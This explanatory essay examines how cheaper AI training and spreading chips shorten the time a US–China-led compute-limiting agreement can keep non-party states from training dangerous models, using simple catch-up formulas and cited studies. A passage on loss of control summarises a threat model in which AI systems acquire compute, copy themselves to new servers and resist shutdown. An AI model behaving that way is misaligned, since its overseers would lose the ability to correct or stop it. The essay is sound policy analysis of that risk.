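# Cheaper AI training and how long an international agreement can leave states out

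## What an AI agreement covers and why its coverage can go out of date

Researchers have proposed that states agree to limit the training of the most capable AI models, somewhat as they have agreed to limit chemical and nuclear weapons. The states bound by such an agreement form a coalition. Each member is a party, and any state outside is a non-party. A coalition can be effective without including every country, because only a few countries at any given time have the chips, money and engineers to train a model at the most advanced level. If all of those countries are parties, the agreement covers all training at that level. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls every year, and AI chips keep spreading. A non-party that could not train a dangerous model when the agreement was signed may therefore be able to do so some years later, without any unusual effort.

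### Training, FLOP and chips

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. To train a language model, a developer runs text through it and has it predict each next word fragment, or token. A program works out how much each weight contributed to the error, then adjusts each one slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This process repeats across trillions of tokens. Further training usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming and the program reinforces whatever led to good answers. The result is a file of weights, and anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model.

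Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding. One such operation is a FLOP (short for floating-point operation), and the total number used to train a model is its training compute. FLOP per second is a different unit, which measures a chip's speed. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a nine followed by 24 zeros. Real models from 2025 used similar amounts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

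Ordinary processors are far too slow for jobs of this size, so developers use accelerators, or AI chips, which are built for the arithmetic of AI. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100, which has a rated speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second and might sustain 40% of that in a real training run. At that pace, 10^25 FLOP takes about 290,000 chip-days. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would take about a month, and 1,000 would take nine or ten months. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, would take about fifty years.

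Governments would like to limit dangerous capability, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Training compute is an attractive thing to limit instead, because developers have to plan and pay for it in advance, and more compute has generally produced a more capable model when methods are held equal. Large amounts of compute also require thousands of costly, specialised chips, which is why Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors could verify a limit. Rules can therefore use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which they apply.

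Training compute is a reliable guide to capability only if training methods stay the same. Developers keep finding better methods and better data, which raises algorithmic efficiency, the capability obtained per unit of training compute. A threshold written as a fixed number of FLOP therefore allows more capable models each year. Scher and colleagues also say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so the original threshold was partly a guess.

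### Rules and proposals in December 2026

The best-known compute threshold in law is in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. If a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the law presumes that it poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These rules do not forbid training above the threshold. The legislators expected the threshold to become outdated, so they gave the Commission the power to amend it as algorithms and hardware improve.

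The newest federal AI agreement in the United States is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI. The accord deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The reported terms include no cap on the size of a training run.

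No binding international cap exists either. One would probably begin with the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place. The two governments discussed AI during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, with modest results. The White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due by November, and a channel of communication for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same two points from the Chinese side. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it remained unclear what would count as an incident and what each government would have to tell the other.

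The follow-up in Shenzhen added little that bears on training. Beforehand, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) described a dialogue in which the two sides would share testing methods and set up the alert channel. After Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump used the same gathering to oppose global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A new US rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect the day the two presidents met (AsiaOne, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026).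 So the two states that would have to lead a coalition are, for now, trying to hold each other back. For roughly this reason, analysts who spoke to ABC News thought substantial cooperation unlikely any time soon (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

Proposals go further than the rules, but most would not bind states. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter would bind nobody until governments had built the tools and agreed on them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September. In November he outlined legislation that would bind frontier developers, with compulsory risk assessments and a government power to block risky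 training.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley whose staff think that building AI far beyond human ability with anything like present methods would probably lead to human extinction. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition whose members prohibit training above a threshold (currently 10^24 FLOP), keep track of AI chips, and restrict research that would undermine the limits. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist today. The draft is useful even to readers who don't share MIRI's view of extinction, because it is specific enough to work out what an agreement would cover.

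### How a sufficient coalition becomes insufficient

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would catch up "likely in a couple of years". They conclude that a halt has to extend to all countries, and they expect a coalition led by the two powers to draw in or restrain nearly everyone else. The estimate of a couple of years is a judgement made in passing and supported by a single citation. Whether it is about right or wrong by a factor of five depends on three quantities, all of which change over time.

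One reason an agreement's coverage can go out of date is that training a dangerous model takes less compute over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, quotes estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. (Barnett also works at MIRI and helped write the draft treaty, so the two texts are not independent sources.) Barnett argues that a compute threshold works only while advanced models need large clusters that inspectors can monitor, and while any model that a developer can train below the threshold is harmless. Falling compute requirements make both conditions less likely to hold. If one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model, Barnett thinks that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

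Parties to the agreement can respond by lowering the threshold, but this does not help with a non-party, because no threshold applies to it. A non-party is held back by a shortage of chips, which matters less as training gets cheaper.

The next quantity is the stock of chips outside the coalition. Conditions now favour control, because a handful of factories make virtually all advanced AI chips and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Barnett judges new production considerably easier to track than chips already sold. But smugglers leave few records, and a government that expects a ban has a reason to stockpile beforehand. Militaries may also refuse to let inspectors count their chips. The outsiders' share of the world total can be a misleading guide to the number of chips they hold, which is what matters. If their share fell from 5% to 1% while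 the world's stock grew tenfold, they would have twice as many chips as before.

The compute an outsider needs also depends on its skill. The least compute that could produce a given model is what a team that knows the best methods would need. A less experienced team will need more, perhaps much more, because it uses older techniques or has to repeat failed runs. The difference shrinks as researchers publish or change employers. Barnett takes some comfort from the small number of people who can meaningfully advance the frontier, since a government would struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. But they could still move to a state that refuses to cooperate, and if AI systems come to do the research themselves, watching human researchers will achieve far less.

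The three quantities multiply. At signing, a non-party might be able to gather only a hundredth of the compute it would need for a dangerous model, which looks like a comfortable margin. If better methods then cut the requirement to a tenth and the country's stock of chips grows tenfold, it will have enough, even though no party has broken the agreement. Improved skill would get it there sooner. The coalition can try to slow each of these changes, but it cannot easily undo them. Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and a failure to track chips as difficult to reverse. This seems right about methods, because a published technique remains available, whereas inspectors can find and seize a hidden cluster.

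### Training a model and copying one

All of this assumes that a state outside the agreement has to train its own model, but it could also download one whose developer has released the weights, or steal one. Either would cost far less than training. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 accelerators to train but only a single cluster of a few accelerators to run. The weights of the leading open-weight models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a home computer drive.

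Copying therefore makes the delay irrelevant. Once a dangerous model is public, a non-party can have it within hours, and the coalition's lead in chips gives it very little protection. Deleting the model would not solve this, because no state can easily prove to its rivals that it has destroyed every copy. The coalition would have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them, even on quite small clusters. Barnett considers that so much harder that it makes more sense to prevent the training of dangerous models altogether. Information security and rules about release protect against copying, and neither depends much on how fast training gets cheaper.

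How long a coalition can leave states out therefore depends mainly on when an outsider could train a dangerous model itself, assuming the parties neither publish one nor let one leak. The line between training a model and obtaining someone else's is not perfectly clean, because an outsider can build on work that others have paid for. It can train a weaker open-weight model further, or train its own model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Both count as training because the outsider still needs chips and time, though fewer chips and less time than if it started from scratch.

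## A simple model of how long outsiders need

A first estimate of how long a shortage of compute can hold back a non-party starts with how quickly a given capability gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives an example from image recognition. Training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better chips doubled computing power per dollar about every two years, and better methods halved the number of operations needed about every nine months. Together, those rates would cut the cost about 160-fold in four years, close to the actual 200-fold fall.

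### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two consequences of this trend. The access effect is that training a model with a given capability costs less each year, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a more capable model each year, which helps rich developers as much as poor ones.

Suppose a large company, a smaller firm and a hobbyist each have a fixed budget, and none can yet afford a particular capability. As training gets cheaper, the large company reaches it first, then the smaller firm and eventually the hobbyist. By that time the large company has moved on to something better. Cheaper training therefore spreads every capability in turn without necessarily narrowing the gap between the richest developer and the rest. The gap does close if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits,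 for example, have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer buys a useful improvement.

For simplicity, Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets better methods at the same time, and that each actor uses only models it has trained. They then relax these assumptions. Large developers have raised their spending much faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, both of which widen their lead.

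The access effect matters most for a state outside an agreement. Pilz and colleagues measure it in dollars, but a state under export controls may have plenty of money and nobody willing to sell it chips. It is safer to measure in FLOP and to treat improvements in methods separately from growth in the number and quality of chips.

### Time to a fixed capability

Suppose that on the day the agreement is signed, a team with the best methods would need C0 operations to train a model with some dangerous capability. If that requirement falls by a factor of g each year, where g is the rate of catch-up progress, then after t years it is C0/g^t.

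Now let K0 be the largest training run the outsider could carry out at signing, and h the factor by which this changes each year. If the outsider adds chips faster than it loses them, h is above 1. If old chips fail and it cannot replace them, h is below 1. After t years its largest run is K0·h^t. The outsider can train the model at the time T when the two quantities meet:

K0·h^T = C0/g^T, so (g·h)^T = C0/K0

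Taking logarithms of both sides gives

T = ln(C0/K0) / (ln g + ln h)

The table gives the number of years an outsider would have to wait if it had a thousandth of the compute it needs. For example, the capability might require 10^27 FLOP while the outsider can manage 10^24, which is about what 290 H100s would do in a hundred days.

| Outsider's compute | g = 1.6 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 20 | g = 60 |
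|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every year (h = 0.5) | never | 17.0 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Stays the same (h = 1) | 14.7 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Doubles every year (h = 2) | 5.9 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Estimates of g cover most of this range. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a best guess of about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60. With a constant chip stock, the wait ranges from nearly fifteen years to twenty months. A coalition could bring in most of the states that matter in fifteen years, but it might not be able to set up an inspectorate in twenty months.

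The differences are largest when g is small. If the coalition assumes g is 1.6 and it turns out to be 3, the coalition has over eight years less than it expected. If it assumes 20 and g turns out to be 60, it loses only about seven months, although it expected to have little time in the first place.

Growth or decay in the outsider's chips matters most when methods improve slowly. At g = 1.6, an outsider whose compute halves every year never has enough, because its compute shrinks faster than the requirement. (This happens whenever g times h is 1 or less.) At g = 60, the same decay delays the outsider by about four months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. An outsider that kept buying a constant share of the world's chips would eventually see its stock grow at about that pace, so export controls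 would achieve something even if they only held h down to 1.

The time an outsider needs grows only with the logarithm of its initial shortfall. With a constant chip stock, each extra factor of ten in the shortfall adds about two years at g = 3 and one year at g = 10. Seizing half of the outsider's chips would delay it by less than eight months at g = 3 and less than four at g = 10. Errors in C0 have the same modest effect, which is some comfort because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. If the true requirement were a tenth of what the coalition believed, the coalition's margin would shrink by one or two years.

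Scher and colleagues guess that, if the United States and China halted alone, the next actor would catch up in "a couple of years". By the formula, an actor with a constant chip stock would make up a ninefold shortfall in two years at g = 3, and a hundredfold shortfall at g = 10. The guess is therefore plausible for an actor that starts fairly close behind. Two years would be too short for one that starts a thousandfold behind, unless g is well above 10 or its chip stock is growing quickly.

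### The lag behind a leader who keeps going

Without an agreement, the leading developer does not stand still. Suppose its training compute grows k-fold each year and a follower always has 1/R of it, so that the follower's compute grows k-fold too. On the day the leader first reaches some capability, the follower has 1/R of the compute required. From then on the requirement falls by a factor of g each year while the follower's compute rises by a factor of k. The reasoning that gave T now gives the follower's capability lag, the time between the leader reaching a capability and the follower reaching it:

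lag = ln R / (ln g + ln k)

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute (R = 10) is about 11 months behind at g = 3 and 7.5 months at g = 10, if both levels of compute grow fourfold a year (k = 4). Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, which would shorten the two lags to about 10 and 7 months.

Faster progress in methods shortens the lag, even though the leader benefits too and the ratio of compute never changes. The follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute, so it can match a capability once better methods have cut the compute needed by a factor of ten, which takes less time when progress is faster. The leader uses its own gains to reach the next capability, and this doesn't stop the compute needed for the last one from falling. Similarly, if two cars ten kilometres apart on a motorway both double their speed,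 they stay ten kilometres apart, but the time between the first and second car passing each bridge halves.

Faster growth in compute has the same effect. If compute stopped growing for both developers (k = 1), a tenfold disadvantage at g = 3 would mean a delay of 25 months instead of 11 months. Growth in compute may slow soon. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and expects runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Developers could compensate by using more chips.

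A short lag between today's companies is therefore a poor guide to how long a coalition has before outsiders catch up. A company that trails by 11 months may have a tenth of the leader's compute and be quadrupling it every year. At the same g, a state with a thousandth of the compute it needs and no way to buy more would take more than six years.

The formulas also assume that methods keep improving at the same rate after the leaders stop. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) questions this with a model in which followers learn much of what they know from the leader. Each month, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap, and learning from the leader closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. Once the leader halts, the follower has less to learn as the gap shrinks, so its progress slows. The time to catch up is then (1 + u)·ln(1 + u)/u times the original lag, where u is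 the ratio of learning to own research at the moment of the halt. If learning supplies four fifths of the follower's progress, u is 4 and the factor is about 2, so a follower six months behind needs about a year to catch up.

In Gan's fuller calibration, the catch-up time is shorter than a year for a follower that breaks out later in a pause, because chips keep accumulating. A follower that breaks out after one year needs 8.6 months to catch up, and one that breaks out after two years needs 5.7. A follower that has as much compute as the leader and makes all its progress through its own research needs only 4.4 months, even if it breaks out at the start of the pause. These figures are illustrative. Gan took the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked out the share of learning that would fit them. Nobody has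 measured that share. Still, it seems right that outsiders would progress more slowly once the leaders had stopped producing methods for them to copy, and to that extent estimating g from past models makes T too short.

### Whether cheap models converge on the best

The lag formula applies to a follower whose budget keeps pace with the leader's. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that even a developer with a fixed budget will end up nearly level with the leader, because extra compute brings diminishing returns.

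Their argument uses a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, for which lower is better. Experiments on language models suggest that loss falls with training compute C roughly as

loss = 1.7 + 1070·C^−0.155

No amount of compute removes the 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remainder by about 30%, so the improvements get smaller in absolute terms as the remainder shrinks. Gundlach and colleagues compare a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on every model with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.6 times more each year. Both get 1.4 times more computing per dollar each year from better chips and 2.8 times more out of each operation from better methods. The meek developer's compute, adjusted for better methods, thus grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's grows 14-fold. If B is what $1,000 buys at the start, about 10^20 FLOP, the difference between their losses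 after t years is

gap = 1070·[(3.9^t·B)^−0.155 − (14^t·B)^−0.155]

With these values the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and falls to 0.09 by the tenth year, when the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large leads a "governance window", when governments can concentrate on a few developers. They conclude that limits on total compute may not be enough to stop frontier capabilities from spreading. The timing is sensitive to the exponent. With the smaller exponent from an earlier study of how loss depends on compute, the gap peaks after about ten years.

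Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence from real models. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the best commercial models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens to use have been catching up quickly with the best models at any price. But those are prices for running a model. For training budgets, they had to use the number of parameters as a rough stand-in, and they found a gap that was constant or perhaps growing.

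They also raise the main objection, which is that there may be no fixed target for everyone to converge on. The formula for loss describes how well a model imitates a fixed body of human text, but developers now also train models on text that other models have produced and by trial and error on tasks. A tiny advantage can also decide the outcome of a contest.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, narrows the claim. It proves that a developer with a fixed budget always converges on the leader if the measure of performance has an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test. If the measure has no upper limit, the gap closes only when performance grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of its logarithm), and many useful measures grow faster than that. For example, the gap in success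 rate on programming tasks that take a person one hour closes, because the rate cannot exceed 100%, but the gap in the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate does not, even though both figures describe the same skill.

"Meek Models" also gives a number that is more useful for planning an agreement: with growth rates much like those above, a fixed-budget developer moves along the leader's path at about 0.55 of the leader's speed. It reaches in year nine what the leader reached in year five, and in year eighteen what the leader reached in year ten. Cheap models can thus come to resemble the best ones in quality while falling further behind them in time. This makes the paper's argument less alarming for a coalition than it first appears, because the formula for T still describes the delay before a fixed-budget developer reaches a given level.

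### Efficiency and spending on compute

All of this assumes that the leaders keep raising their budgets. They might instead spend less as training gets cheaper. Many commentators predicted this in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models. An essay from Epoch AI argued instead that better methods lead developers to spend more on compute.

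It gives two reasons. First, a large training run becomes more worthwhile when the same compute yields a better model, which is the performance effect again. Second, when AI becomes cheaper relative to human labour, customers buy more of it, so developers need more chips to serve them. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold during the years when methods were improving fastest, which fits these reasons. Efficiency did not stop the boom, though investors had other reasons to spend.

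The essay cautions against assuming that such a rebound will always happen. Most studies find that people use less energy when efficiency improves, despite some rebound. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then fell as a share of GDP, probably because most buyers had what they needed. Spending on AI could also level off unless AI replaces human labour on a large scale, which Epoch AI considers plausible.

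The rebound is only a partial reply to Gundlach and colleagues. In their model, the leader already spends 3.6 times more each year, and the gap in loss still closes. The rebound matters more on measures without an upper limit, where a leader who keeps spending can stay ahead indefinitely.

Under an agreement, the rebound might work against the coalition. Parties that have capped their training cannot respond to better methods with larger runs, but a non-party can. Each chip also becomes more valuable to the non-party as methods improve, which gives it a reason to pay smugglers more or invest in its own factories. The formula for T treats g and h as independent, so if a high g tends to raise h, the true wait is shorter than the formula gives.

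### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formulas describe an outsider by its compute alone, but it is easy to add some of the effect of skill. If an inexperienced team needs ten times the minimum compute, it waits about two years longer at g = 3 and one year longer at g = 10. If it learns of each new method a year late and its chip stock is constant, it waits one more year. Delays in learning new methods have probably grown. In a longer version of their paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note that OpenAI published the details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about how it built GPT-4 in 2023, which leaves rivals to rely on leaks, people who change employers and their own discoveries.

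Training data are harder to fit into the model. Part of g comes from better data, and an outsider cannot always copy a data set as easily as an idea. If the best data stay inside a few companies, the outsider's own g will be lower than the published figure.

Inference compute, the computing used to run a finished model, can help the outsider. Models often do better with more time on each problem, so a weaker model given more time may match a stronger one. Gundlach and colleagues use a rule from earlier work that doubling training compute and halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged. If that held over a wide range, an outsider could reach the same performance with a tenth of the training compute by using ten times the inference compute on every answer. But it would need chips for that inference, and Barnett notes that dangerous amounts of inference might be possible only on large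 clusters that inspectors already watch.

The value of g may also differ between small and large training runs, and it may depend on compute, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes this dependence in its model, so slower growth in compute also slows the improvement of methods. If that assumption is right, a coalition that restricts chips lowers g as well as h, and outsiders need more time than a g estimated from the boom years would imply.

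Methods also improve in jumps. The formula smooths these into a yearly average, which is reasonable over a decade but less so over two or three years. A single discovery that cut the requirement tenfold would shorten the wait by about two years at g = 3 and one year at g = 10. Barnett thinks an entirely new and far more efficient approach could make compute thresholds obsolete, though he considers this more speculative than continued gradual progress.

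## Whether a fixed level of capability or the gap to the leader matters

A coalition can work out the time T until an outsider can train a model with some fixed capability, and how far the outsider lags behind a leader that keeps advancing. Which of these it should watch depends on what makes a model dangerous. Some capabilities may have an absolute threshold, meaning they are dangerous at a fixed level no matter who else has them. Others are dangerous only when they exceed what leaders or defenders have, so their threshold is relative.

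### The two standards

Barnett uses absolute thresholds, defining a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, substantially help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do either. Such a model would threaten everyone, wherever its developer was based. Having a better model would not protect the coalition, so T is the number that matters, and each year of efficiency gains leaves the coalition worse off.

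On the relative view, the same model can be dangerous in one year and harmless in another. Suppose an AI system can find and exploit a certain kind of software flaw. Attackers who get it first can break into any computer that has the flaw. But if defenders have already used a better system to find and patch these flaws, the attackers have nothing to exploit. The lag is then what matters, because it limits how long defenders have to finish patching.

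AI policy researcher Helen Toner similarly distinguishes "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". A policy aimed at the most advanced models can concentrate on the few developers with the largest clusters, but one aimed at a fixed capability has to cover more people every year. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) likewise expect limits on an absolute level of capability to reach ever smaller actors, perhaps one day individual citizens. They think limits on relative performance may remain more feasible.

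These arguments are about enforcement and don't show that the danger itself depends on the gap to the leader. If a model could guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus, being hard to police wouldn't make it any less dangerous.

### Which risks fit which standard

Biological weapons mostly fit the absolute standard, because better AI does not reliably produce a defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable program for predicting how proteins behave might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker program. The threshold can still move for other reasons. For example, an attacker would need more help if every company that makes DNA to order screened its orders properly.

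A non-party government could already hire trained virologists, but a dangerous model would let more people without such training attempt an attack if they had access to it. For this risk, the coalition may therefore have more to fear from a developer in a non-party state releasing a model's weights than from the state itself.

Cyberattacks fit the relative standard better. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, suggest that defenders with advanced models could find vulnerabilities before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. Toner, however, treats hacking critical infrastructure as a fixed-capability problem. Both can be right, since a patch protects only the computers on which someone installs it. The coalition's lead helps protect a browser that updates itself overnight, but does almost nothing for a water company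 that cannot replace its control software for ten years. In practice, that company's risk depends on whether attackers reach a fixed level of capability.

Military advantage is the clearest case in which the gap to the leader matters. Pilz and colleagues describe zero-sum competition, where all the value comes from outperforming an opponent and a slight edge can bring a large reward. They have markets and courtrooms in mind, but the same reasoning applies to war. A non-party's military AI matters to the coalition mainly in comparison with the coalition's own. This is only partly reassuring, because a coalition that fell slightly behind could lose a great deal.

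Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it, fits the view that a fixed level of capability matters. Barnett describes systems that might obtain computing power, copy themselves to new servers and resist attempts to shut them down. Barnett cites countermeasures including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet, but even those might fail. A more advanced AI could perhaps contain an escaped one, but the coalition would first have to control its own AI. Pilz and colleagues point out that if advanced models are hard to control, using them for defence will be difficult too.

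Bernardi and colleagues consider a slower loss of control, in which companies and governments hand decisions to AI because it seems to make them more efficiently. Limits on automation and requirements for human approval could help in that case, so time to prepare has some value.

It is less clear whether the danger from AI that automates AI research depends on a fixed level of capability or on the gap to the leader. Barnett counts it as dangerous at a fixed level because such a system could improve methods quickly just by running, which takes far fewer chips than training. In the formula for T, it would raise g and bring every other deadline forward. A coalition that kept advancing would probably have had such systems first and might be well ahead by the time an outsider trained one, but a coalition that had halted would not have that lead.

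### What a halt does to the lead

The follower with a tenth of the leader's compute stays 11 months behind as long as both keep going (at g = 3 and k = 4). Defenders therefore have 11 months with each new capability before the follower gets it.

If the leader is a coalition and it halts while the follower continues at the same pace, the follower's 11-month lag shrinks by a month every month until it catches up. The capability level at which the coalition halts acts like the performance ceilings that Pilz and colleagues describe, except that outsiders can pass it.

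Suppose further that some dangerous capability needs ten times the compute of the coalition's last model. The follower then has to make up a hundredfold shortfall, which takes 22 months whether or not the coalition halts, because in the simple model the follower's progress does not depend on the leader's. If the coalition continues, it reaches the capability in month 11 and has 11 months to study it and build defences before the follower reaches it. If the coalition halts, the follower reaches it first, and the coalition may not learn what the capability looks like until someone uses it.

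This is a fairly strong case against halting when the concern is cyberattacks or military advantage. When the concern is loss of control, it favors halting, because the coalition would create the danger 11 months early in order to study it. Thieves might also steal the model during those months. And if outsiders learn much of what they know from the leaders, as Gan's model of catching up assumes, a halt would delay the follower too.

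A coalition that halts AI development also keeps its chips. Pilz and colleagues note that even when models are near a performance ceiling, large developers can run many more copies of them or run them faster. A coalition with a thousand times an outsider's computing power could search its own software for flaws far more thoroughly than the outsider could, at least until the outsider had a much better model.

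### Preparing defences during the lag

Heim and Pilz call the time between a leader's discovery of a capability and its wider spread a "critical period". During this time, leading developers can tell governments what is coming so that governments can prepare. Toner's term is an "adaptation buffer", which starts once there is a clear forecast that a dangerous capability is coming and ends when models with that capability are widely available. Better forecasts would start the buffer sooner, and modest restrictions on access would extend it. Toner therefore supports some delay, but objects to a policy that aims to keep a fixed capability out of reach indefinitely.

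Toner, who is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity, sketches some large projects that governments could use the time for. To defend against cyberattacks, they could help infrastructure companies rework their security and encourage developers to build the newest AI capabilities into defensive software before attackers have them. To defend against biological attacks, they could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and invest in drugs that work against many viruses at once.

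Bernardi and colleagues sort such measures by the stage of an attack they address. Avoidance makes an attack harder or less attractive, defence stops it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage. For an attack on an electricity grid, avoidance includes prosecuting attackers across borders, defence includes finding and patching flaws with AI, and remedy includes backup power for hospitals and practice in restarting the grid. None of these measures depends on stopping the capability from spreading, so they would still help if the coalition had misjudged T.

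Another argument concerns the burden of enforcement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, spending and even military confrontation, and that it was at least somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium. Chips are a comparable bottleneck only while dangerous training needs a lot of them.

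The main reply is that defences against some attacks cannot be ready before the lag runs out, and faster progress in AI shortens the lag. Some preparations might speed up too, but vaccine factories and new control systems for power stations still take time to build. Bernardi and colleagues observe that society took decades to act on the known harms of smoking. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, that several threats could arrive together, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Toner also leaves AI takeover out of the argument, because humanity has no experience of adapting to machines more capable than itself.

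Defence can also be intrusive. Pilz and colleagues mention security systems that would need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval. They also mention that protection against manipulation might involve monitoring private messages. They think governments may have to limit the capability itself where defences are too invasive or the attacker's advantage is too great.

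Still, many useful preparations can be made before anyone has seen the dangerous model. Masks work against viruses that nobody has designed yet, and a hospital generator works whatever caused the power cut. A coalition could continue these preparations after halting, though it would give up defences that depend on having the best AI. There is little evidence that governments are using the time well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts to build resilience uneven and largely untested. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes ways to measure how well a society could cope with a forecast shock. These measurements would at least show a coalition whether its defences were improving as fast as T was shrinking.

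### A laboratory test of the biological threshold

If help with biological weapons has an absolute threshold, a coalition needs to know roughly where it is. The best direct evidence comes from a randomized trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the latest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

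Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). Chance alone could easily produce this difference. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

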